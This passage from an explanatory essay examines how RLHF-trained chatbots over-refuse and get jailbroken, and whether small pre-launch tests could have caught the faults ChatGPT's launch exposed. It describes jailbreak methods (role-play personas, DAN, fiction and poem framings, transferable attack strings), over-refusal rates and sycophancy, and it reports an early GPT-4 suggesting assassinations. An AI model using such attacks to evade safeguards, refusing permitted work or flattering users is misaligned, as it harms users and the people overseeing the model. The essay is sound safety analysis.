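A dangerous reply with a safety score (s) of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal with s at 1 and a helpfulness score (h) of 0.1 gets a reward of only 0.1, while a safe general overview with h at 0.6 gets 0.6. A refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives can also score well on helpfulness, so the reward encourages the model to do more than refuse.

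To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one with the new reward and one to refuse in the old way. Both models replied to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on topics related to illicit behavior, and outside reviewers compared the replies. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe and 87% of the old model's.

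This is good evidence that the method makes replies more useful, but weaker evidence that it reduces over-refusal. In OpenAI's automated grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where an explanation replaced a flat refusal, and only slightly on harmless ones. GPT-5 can be stricter than the older o3. When asked for the electrical details of igniting fireworks from a distance, o3 supplied them, while GPT-5 declined and pointed to safety standards and professional suppliers.

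Supervised fine-tuning can also cause or prevent over-refusal, depending on how the example replies are written. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of 2,048 safety examples. When the examples contained only a refusal, the model complied with 16% of XSTest's safe prompts. When they contained only the reasons for refusing, it complied with 70%. Both models complied with at most 2% of the harmful prompts. The model can learn a stock refusal without learning what makes a request dangerous, because the same words fit every dangerous request, whereas a reason has to fit the particular case.

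### Refusals in 2026

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has "among the lowest over-refusal rates" of any recent model on harmless requests. On coding tasks related to computer security, however, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Developers' models still differ widely in how often they refuse biology prompts. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of biological research prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. Some of the prompts are borderline, so not every refusal is a mistake. One way of framing the same requests raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%.

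Some of today's refusals come from separate classifiers rather than the model's training, so users who meet them learn little about RLHF. Anthropic's most capable public models have classifiers that block requests or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic says that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but will still block some harmless uses. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* says that about 5% of a user's queries go to a weaker model, and argues that this is tolerable because the realistic alternative is to use the weaker model all the time.

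| Step | Laboratory assistants | Public models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | No clear date | April 2022, in Anthropic's advice to other developers |
| Observed | April 2022, at Anthropic | By July 2023, by Meta's staff and by users |
| Measured | April 2022, as a conflict between the two goals | July 2023, by Meta; August 2023, by outside researchers |
| Explained | April 2022, through the way Anthropic collected comparisons | 2023, in part, through sensitive words and the system prompt |
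| Acted on | April 2022, with more helpfulness prompts | 2023, when Meta removed the system prompt; March 2024, with Claude 3 |

People may have observed over-refusal in public models before July 2023, because ChatGPT had been out since November 2022, and OpenAI warned at its launch that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it can answer. An earlier complaint about ChatGPT would still come after Anthropic's paper. Users of OpenAI's API also had little chance to find the fault before that paper, because InstructGPT's training didn't include a separate effort to make the model harmless, as Bai and colleagues noted in April 2022.

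## Jailbreaks: what did the public find that testers had not?

Jailbreaks are the opposite failure to over-refusal, since they get a model to answer what it learned to refuse. ChatGPT's users found working jailbreaks within a day of its launch, but researchers had been attacking chatbots for years, and Anthropic had already found the type of jailbreak that became famous in December 2022.

### Attacks before ChatGPT

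In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings of text that make a model misbehave whatever the user writes next. They needed access to a model's internals to find such a string, but one they found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a version three times the size. They warned that people could distribute these strings widely for anyone to use. This anticipated how jailbreaks would spread, although the strings weren't jailbreaks themselves, because GPT-2 was a base model with no refusals to get around.

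In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) paid crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. They collected 5,784 conversations, in which roughly a quarter of the bots' messages were offensive. They expected users to attack deployed chatbots in the same way, and used the conversations to train classifiers that detect offensive messages.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, February 2022) used one language model to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot followed a written prompt and had no RLHF training. It gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, more than 40% of its questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of all its questions contained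 the same word. Because of this mode collapse, the model found one weakness reliably and probably missed others.

### Anthropic's hired testers

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) was the first of these studies to include models trained with RLHF. Its 324 hired testers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from models of three sizes, and about a fifth of the attempts were against RLHF models. Across all the models, the testers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful.

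According to an automatic harmlessness score, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds of model did not, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The RLHF models might have done well on the automatic score partly by learning what earns a high score, since it came from the kind of reward model used to train them. People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Agreement among four raters was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

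According to the study's discussion of its limitations, Anthropic's staff had also attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the hired testers' data. In one type, which they called "roleplay attacks", the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. So Anthropic had observed, named and published this kind of jailbreak by September 2022, at least two months before ChatGPT came out.

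The hired testers had reasons to be less inventive than the staff. Anthropic paid most of them per set of five conversations, and some reused a template to finish faster. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned from code. Malware was among the first things ChatGPT's users extracted. OpenAI had already written rules against it for Codex, so developers knew about the risk even though Anthropic's test had not covered it.

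### ChatGPT's first weeks

OpenAI tested ChatGPT before releasing it. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike said that everybody at the company had tried to break the model, that outside groups had done the same, and that trusted users had tried it early. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said these tests had produced some unwanted replies, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also gave. The team therefore considered the model safe enough to release as a research preview.

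Users got around ChatGPT's refusals in "less than a day", according to *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), a forum post that lists their methods and records which still worked when tested. Many of the methods used personas or fiction. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a newsletter article from the following week, called the safeguards brittle because the model refused a blunt question about burglary but answered it when it was part of a story. An entry in the AI Incident Database, *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*, links to 11 reports of such cases.

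Most of the general types of jailbreak were already known, but users produced variants much faster than any paid team had, and shared them. Hired testers' successful attacks had gone into a dataset that helped to train the next model, while ChatGPT users posted theirs on social media, where thousands of people could copy them without any skill of their own. One user's role-play prompt, known as DAN, became popular on a forum and then spread much further. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, some people found within days that it had stopped working, and others reworked it.

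By early 2023, people were posting jailbreak prompts on a website called Jailbreak Chat and voting on them. Fortune (2023) described a growing community of anonymous Reddit users, technology workers and professors. Sharing let others reuse one person's successful prompt, and some prompts worked on many different requests. That spring, academics tried four of the site's most popular prompts on GPT-4. Three worked on at least half of 32 harmful requests, and the best of them later worked on 86% of 317 new ones. The same prompts almost never worked on Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

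### Was OpenAI surprised?

People argued at the time about whether OpenAI had expected this. Three months after the release, Leike told Heaven that "it's not like we didn't know that jailbreaking was possible before the release", and Agarwal said the company hadn't completely missed the problem. The launch post partly supports their recollections. In it, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions, but didn't say how easily users could get around a refusal. The company could have settled the argument by publishing an encrypted list of the attacks it knew about before the launch and revealing the contents a week later.

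According to its own staff, OpenAI knew the type of fault but not what people would do with it. Leike said it was very hard to foresee which safety problems would matter once people were using a system. John Schulman, a cofounder, had underestimated how much users would probe the model's politics. Agarwal thought ChatGPT's popularity had made "issues that we knew existed really bubble up and become critical". OpenAI began adding the jailbreaks it found to its training and test data, and had chatbots attack one another to produce more.

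### Why trained refusals fail

In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two causes of jailbreaks, and later work has mostly built on their explanation. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a user can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other two aims. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

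The ideal solution for RLHF given earlier shows how both causes work. Let Δ be the extra reward for refusing a request x rather than complying. Then

odds of refusing = [ ρ(refuse|x) / ρ(comply|x) ] · exp( Δ/β ).

With Δ at 1 and β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 148. If the starting model was equally likely to refuse or comply, the tuned model refuses 99.3% of the time. If a user rewords the request so that the starting model would be 1,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse, the tuned model refuses only 13% of the time, although the reward favors refusal as strongly as before. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise this to 96%, but it would also amplify every other preference in the reward, including any mistaken preference for refusing harmless requests.

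In mismatched generalization, the model may not have learned to prefer refusal because no safety example resembled the request. If it has not, Δ is effectively zero, and the model complies as often as the starting model would.

Wei and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to design new attacks. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 almost always refused these requests without an attack. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The best single attack on GPT-4 succeeded 94% of the time, and the best on Claude 84%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply addressed the request, without checking whether the reply was accurate or useful to a criminal.

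The researchers also tested attacks without the part that was supposed to create the conflict between objectives. On GPT-4, one attack went from succeeding on eight requests to succeeding on none, which supports their explanation well. Another went from seven to two, which could be chance. The researchers acknowledged that they could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because neither company had published its training data.

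Wei and colleagues' results for Claude show the limits of fixing one type of attack at a time. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and it resisted those attacks so firmly that it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, but other types of attack still worked. Greater ability did not solve the problem either, because GPT-4 understood some disguised requests that GPT-3.5 could not, and sometimes complied with them. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

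### A limit of the training

Jailbreaks differ from most other failures blamed on RLHF because a base model has no trained refusals to bypass. In Anthropic's study, RLHF made replies less harmful on average than those of a plain language model, though every kind of model still produced some harmful ones. A jailbreak reveals a limit of that protection, but it isn't evidence that RLHF made the model more dangerous.

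Training for helpfulness is a partial exception because it makes a model better at carrying out instructions, including harmful ones. OpenAI had found this when it asked InstructGPT to be biased, and Ganguli and colleagues likewise said that role-play attacks exploit the model's helpfulness. A developer that trained for helpfulness and neglected safety could therefore make misuse easier, but the fault would be in what the developer chose to reward.

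### Mass use or access?

Wei and colleagues needed only to send prompts and read replies. Their best attacks outperformed the popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat. In the same month, The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023) reported that researchers, including two at Carnegie Mellon University, had developed attacks on openly available models that also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. This surprised the researchers, although in 2019 Wallace and colleagues had seen attacks carry over between models. Both projects show that a few outsiders can find jailbreaks without help from the public.

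Later research on jailbreaks doesn't show that outsiders would have found them before ChatGPT. Wei and colleagues began from jailbreaks that users had already made famous. Earlier, people with access to OpenAI's API had little reason to look for jailbreaks, because InstructGPT usually did what they asked even when the result could be harmful. ChatGPT introduced trained refusals and a mass audience at the same time, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed to the discovery of jailbreaks.

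| Step | A single successful attack | Attacks that people share and reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | October 2020, for deployed chatbots | August 2019, for strings that work on any input |
| Observed | By September 2022, by Anthropic's staff | December 2022, among ChatGPT's users |
| Measured | By September 2022, with hired testers | July 2023, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude |
| Explained | July 2023, through competing objectives and narrow safety training | July 2023, by the same account |
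| Acted on | By September 2022, by training on testers' attacks | By March 2023, by training on users' jailbreaks |

The public has a good claim to only one discovery in the table, that shared jailbreaks work in practice. This was still useful to learn, because a developer can more easily tolerate an attack that takes an expert an afternoon than one that anyone can copy and paste.

### Robustness in 2026

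Developers have made jailbreaks harder, partly by adding separate classifiers to the trained refusals, but have not eliminated them. OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025) describes a test of 25 models by Italy's Icaro Lab, in which harmful requests written as poems got past the safeguards 62% of the time. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026) reported that attacks a model resists separately can succeed when combined, and attributed this to mismatched generalization.

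A single reported jailbreak can now have large consequences. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both for all customers to comply. In a statement that Willison quoted, the company said it understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had uncovered only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

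Another security expert whom Willison quoted denied that this was a jailbreak. The prompts had asked the model to find and fix bugs, as software defenders do every day, and the expert argued that Anthropic couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at defense. If the expert is right, better training against jailbreaks wouldn't have helped, because the dispute was about which requests the model should refuse.

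## Could small-scale testing have found what ChatGPT's launch exposed?

Users got around ChatGPT's refusals within a day of its launch, although OpenAI's staff, outside groups and trusted early users had all tried the model first. Schulman later told Manke of UC Berkeley that OpenAI had also tested the chat model on "maybe 30 or 40 friends and family", who liked it but didn't rave about it. They may be the beta testers he mentioned to Heaven, who used earlier versions for a few months and had a good impression. A good impression is weak evidence that a model has few faults, because people also like flattery and confident mistakes.

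### What OpenAI checked, and what surprised it

OpenAI judged ChatGPT by the standard it had used for earlier models. Schulman told Heaven that the biggest worry was invented facts. But InstructGPT invented facts too, and OpenAI's "limited evaluations" suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safe than other models, so the company went ahead. This was a reasonable way to compare two models, but it was little help in predicting how the launch would go, because the biggest change was in who would use the model. InstructGPT's users had come through an API meant for developers, while anyone could open a ChatGPT account.

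The size of the audience surprised the team more than any fault did. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't know it had launched. Schulman told Manke that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT because the company had already finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model.

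One of the surprises did concern the model's behavior. Schulman had underestimated how much users would probe ChatGPT's politics, and he thought better choices in collecting the training data might have lessened the problem. A few testers with different political views could have found it by asking the same questions.

### How many conversations a test needs

A fault that occurs in a share p of conversations has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of appearing at least once in n conversations. If p is 5%, 60 conversations give a 95% chance. If 40 friends and relatives held 25 conversations each, they would have less than a 10% chance of meeting a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Raising that chance to 95% would take 30,000 conversations. ChatGPT's first million users would have met the same fault about 100 times if each had held one conversation.

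Meeting a fault doesn't help unless the tester recognizes it. If testers do so with probability q, the chance of finding the fault becomes

1 − (1 − pq)^n,

and a 95% chance takes about 3/(pq) conversations. Suppose a model flatters the user in one conversation out of 20, and testers notice one case in 50. They would need about 3,000 conversations, as many as for a fault that everyone notices but that occurs only once in 1,000.

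In this formula, noticing flattery is random each time. In practice, some people would notice it at once and others never would. If only 2% of people would ever notice it, a group of 40 has a 55% chance of including at least one of them, however long the test runs, and a group of 150 has a 95% chance. These figures are for a random sample, but the friends and relatives of AI researchers may have a lot in common.

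A developer can also raise p, the chance that a prompt exposes a failure, by choosing the prompts. Meta's Llama 2 wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, so a tester would need about 6,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one false refusal. The rate was 27% on harmless prompts that Meta had picked because they looked dangerous, so a tester would need only ten of those for the same chance.

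### What limits each failure

The seven failures blamed on RLHF differ in what makes them hard for a small group to find.

| Failure | Main limit on a small test | A small test that gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Recognition, on subjects the tester doesn't know | Questions with known answers |
| Overoptimization | Recognition, because a tester sees only one version | Ratings of versions trained for different lengths of time |
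| Calibration loss | Recognition, because no single answer shows it | A few hundred exam questions |
| Mode collapse | Recognition, because each answer looks fine | Many answers to one prompt, read together |
| Sycophancy | Recognition; for effects on people, time | The same poem, with and without a claim to have written it |
| Over-refusal | Rarity in ordinary requests | Harmless requests that look dangerous |
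| Jailbreaks | Motive to keep attacking | Attackers paid for results |

For five of the seven failures, the main difficulty is recognizing the problem, and having more users does little to help. For example, more than 90% of the ChatGPT jokes that two researchers collected in 2023 were the same 25 jokes. A tester who asked for ten jokes would have had about an 80% chance of getting a repeat, or more if some of the 25 were especially common. Ten testers who asked for one joke each would have noticed nothing unless they compared their jokes.

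The chance of finding a jailbreak depends on how hard people try. A company can pay testers to keep trying and let them share their methods, but it is harder to recruit testers as varied as the people who attacked ChatGPT for fun.

The chance of detecting an effect that builds up over time depends on how many people a trial follows, not how many conversations it includes. If one person in 1,000 comes to rely on a chatbot in a harmful way within three months, a trial with 300 people has a 26% chance of including such a case. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 people, and the trial would still have to last three months. These effects didn't become apparent quickly after ChatGPT's launch either. OpenAI wrote about people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in May 2025, two and a half years after the launch.

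Some faults are easier for a small group to find because only experts can recognize them. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reports that OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to test GPT-4 over six months. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Most of ChatGPT's users couldn't have judged whether such an answer was dangerous or nonsense.

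### Pilots that found faults and changed little

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude Bing chatbot called "Sidney". The chatbot had argued with the user, kept returning to a fictional battle between its creator and "Sophia", and written, "I do not care or respect your feedback." Willison (2023) linked to the complaint the following February, when the new Bing had just become notorious for the same behavior. The forum no longer exists, but the thread is archived.

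Fortune (2023) credits the find to Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic, who thought Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia before bringing it to the United States. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* notes that the rude and aggressive replies after the launch resembled those that testers in India had received. Microsoft responded to the bad publicity by limiting people to five chats per session and 50 per day.

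A small public test had produced a clear example of the fault more than two months before the February launch, and a user had recognized it and described it in a forum post. This doesn't show that Microsoft knew about the fault when it launched. The company told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing more than a year before, so the model in India may have differed from the one launched in February. The post also gives no failure rate, and it isn't clear that anyone responsible for the launch had read it.

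The Bing case provides little evidence about RLHF because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has confirmed how the model was trained. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing ran on "one of our next-generation models", which Microsoft had customized for search, and that the model incorporated advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5.

There is a better documented case from OpenAI's own testing of GPT-4, which began before ChatGPT's launch. Nathan, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, describes getting access in August 2022 as a customer, joining the company's group of testers and spending about 80 hours a week on the model for two months. The group had around 30 members, of whom perhaps half were engaged, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. (The Financial Times' count of 50 may cover a longer period.)

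OpenAI had used a lot of RLHF to make the first version helpful and none to make it refuse. When Nathan posed as an opponent of AI who wanted to slow its progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI then supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but this version still didn't refuse when Nathan asked how to kill as many people as possible. Nathan warned that OpenAI didn't have the model under control, and the company replied, "thank you for the feedback". It later removed Nathan from the group for discussing the model with people outside the company.

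Nathan found ChatGPT's safeguards far more effective than those in the tests, so OpenAI had improved its methods in the meantime, whether or not the testers' reports contributed. But one of Nathan's original prompts, which had the model carry out spear-phishing (fraud that targets a particular person), worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, about a year later. This is one tester's account, and OpenAI may have had reasons for its priorities that it didn't share. If it is accurate, a bigger test would have made no difference to that fault, because OpenAI already had the report and didn't act on it. Similarly, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts.

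### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If a failure is hard to find because it is rare, a developer may be able to estimate the risk without ever seeing it happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use the information in failed attacks. A model that refuses a prompt once might comply if someone sent the same prompt 5,000 times. The share of replies that show the unwanted behavior is the prompt's elicitation probability. The paper estimates it by sampling many replies, or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

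They then look at the riskiest prompts in the test. Let P(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. In their data it tended to follow

−log P(n) = C · n^(−c),

where C and c are positive constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−4), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−3). The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. According to the formula, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.25 at 10,000 and about 1.7 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore elicit the behavior about 2% of the time, although nobody has tested more than 1,000 prompts.

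Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That fell to 72% over their wider range of tests, which included samples of only 100 prompts. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin: a forecast of 2% would count as correct if the true value were anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. But a developer deciding whether to release a model would rather have that estimate than a test that found no failures.

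OpenAI could have done something similar in 2022, because the method needs only a set of prompts, many sampled replies and a way of checking them. But OpenAI would have had to decide in advance which behavior to look for, so the method wouldn't have helped with failures that nobody recognized. The method also relies on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. ChatGPT's users, however, copied and improved successful jailbreaks, and the experiments didn't include attackers who adapt.

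*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyzes this weakness mathematically. It shows that the forecasts normally overestimate the risk of failure, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it when the test happens to miss a rare kind of prompt that often causes failure, such as a new style of jailbreak.

### Learning from real conversations

Two other methods begin with conversations that people have already had. Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns in them without requiring staff to read the originals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, a model writes a title and description for each group, and an analyst browses the results. For most purposes, Clio discards groups with too few users. The paper reports finding no private information in the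 groups from 5,000 conversations, though *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since examined how an attacker might extract some from this kind of output.

Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues give no comparable rate for finding a model's faults.

Anthropic used Clio to discover that its safety classifiers had been flagging harmless conversations about résumés, computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, while often missing translations of sexually explicit text. Clio also helped uncover a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. An analyst can color Clio's groups of conversations by how often the model refused, which would be a quick way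 to look for over-refusal. But Clio only finds patterns that recur across many conversations, so its designers don't recommend it for rare behavior.

OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model, which it first described in December 2025 and extended in June 2026, looks for faults directly. OpenAI reports that its median forecast of how often a fault would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about ten times as large. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't reproduce ChatGPT's tools and settings closely enough. Without that mismatch, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. For larger changes, replay was much better than OpenAI's usual difficult prompts at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. The lead narrowed when Williams and colleagues also included small changes, with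 replay correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 of its real replies for new kinds of misbehavior. A fault that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies would almost certainly have appeared ten times or more in that sample, but they had to assume that their automated auditor would recognize any fault with ten cases. The auditor found nothing new, which is reassuring only if that assumption holds. The main evidence for the assumption is the calculator trick in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common.

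Users' reactions can help an auditor recognize a fault. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to include a violation of the company's rules for its models. In one, the user asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted entire rows. The user discovered the problem only after running the macro and losing all their data. A contractor who rated the code without running it could easily have missed the problem.

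None of this was available in 2022. Sheahan found that even OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024, was not good enough for this kind of auditing, so ChatGPT's testers would have had to read the conversations themselves. Even today, replay is unlikely to find very rare failures. A million replayed conversations have about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and OpenAI still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests to find those. It also uses a method it developed, called LASER, to pick out the conversations most worth checking.

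### Could volunteers supply the conversations?

Supporters of deployment can object that both Clio and replay need data from a released product. If a company has to launch one chatbot to learn how to test the next, it still learned something from the first launch that it could not have learned from research.

Volunteers might provide the data instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with private ChatGPT data. The estimated rates of misaligned behavior were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1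 even used its calculator trick at close to the real rate, although the original users had been talking to much older models.

The volunteers' conversations were less useful for faults involving tools and long tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for other faults. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. This limitation would have mattered less for ChatGPT in 2022, which had no tools.

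Volunteers also use chatbots differently from customers. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and that another public collection had more conversations testing a model's limits. People who know that strangers will read their messages may avoid personal subjects. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the conversations private, as it does with customers' data.

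WildChat can't show what volunteers would have done in 2022, because its users already knew about ChatGPT and many had presumably read about jailbreaks and invented citations. People who had never seen a good chatbot might have taken months to think of asking one for legal research or advice about a breakup. The best remaining argument for the launch is that a public that shares its ideas discovers new uses faster than a few hundred people working separately.

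For the more ordinary faults, the panel could have been fairly small, and OpenAI could have afforded it. If 300 people held ten conversations a week for ten weeks, they would produce 30,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 10,000.

### An experiment that would settle it

A developer could answer this question by comparing what a panel finds before a launch with what the public finds afterwards. It might recruit 3,000 people to use an unreleased model privately for three months, for whatever purposes they like. A separate group would attack the model, earn money for each success and share its methods. Everyone would report problems in their own words, because a checklist would cover only the faults that somebody had already thought of.

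Before the launch, outside researchers would turn the reports into a list of faults with estimated rates and deposit a sealed copy. A second team that hadn't seen the list would then catalog the faults the public found in the first three months. Williams and colleagues came fairly close to this with GPT-5.4. They registered their forecasts before its release, revised them after the release, and only then looked at the results. But they forecast the rates of 20 known faults, and their data came from a product that was already public.

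The panel's records would also show how large a test needs to be. The researchers could draw random groups of 40 or 300 people from the 3,000 and see which faults each group would have found on its own. They could also estimate how many faults the whole panel missed. Suppose one half of the panel lists 20 faults, the other half lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second half has found 50% of the first half's faults. If it has also found 50% of all faults, then its 15 are half of a total of about 30. The two lists cover 25, so the panel has missed about five. The real number missed would probably be higher, because both halves are likely to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

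If the public soon found common faults that 3,000 people had missed, mass use would have contributed more than extra testers, such as shared attacks or uses that nobody on the panel had thought of. If the faults were on the sealed list and the developer had launched without fixing them, testing would have worked, but the developer would have ignored the results. A single launch could be unusual, so several developers would need to repeat the experiment. Nobody can run it on ChatGPT now, because anyone testing the 2022 model would already know what to look for.
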